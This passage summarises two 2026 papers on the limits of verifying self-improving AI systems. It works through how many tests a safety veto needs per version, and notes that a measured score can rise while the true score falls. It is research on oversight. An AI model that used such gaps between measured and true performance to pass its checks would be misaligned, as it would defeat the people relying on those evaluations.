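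*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposals can refer to themselves and to the rule that judges them, no rule that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This holds even if the rule is hidden from the proposer. Such a guarantee is possible if the number of proposals is finite and the evaluation has a fixed limit, but it then covers only the measured score, which can rise in every round while the true score falls.

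*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) covers loops that run forever. It proves that, under a broad class of schedules for allocating the allowed risk, no rule can both accept improvements without end and keep the sum of its chances of accepting an unsafe change finite.

Real loops eventually stop, which makes the requirement much easier to meet. If a run applies the veto 300 times and allows a 5% total risk of accepting an unsafe change, the chance of accepting one can be up to 1 in 6,000 per use. Suppose a change is unsafe if it raises the share of unsafe answers from 2% to 12%. The veto then needs about 250 tests per version to stay within that limit while still accepting 80% of harmless changes. If a rise from 2% to 3% already counts as unsafe, it needs about 9,600 tests per version.
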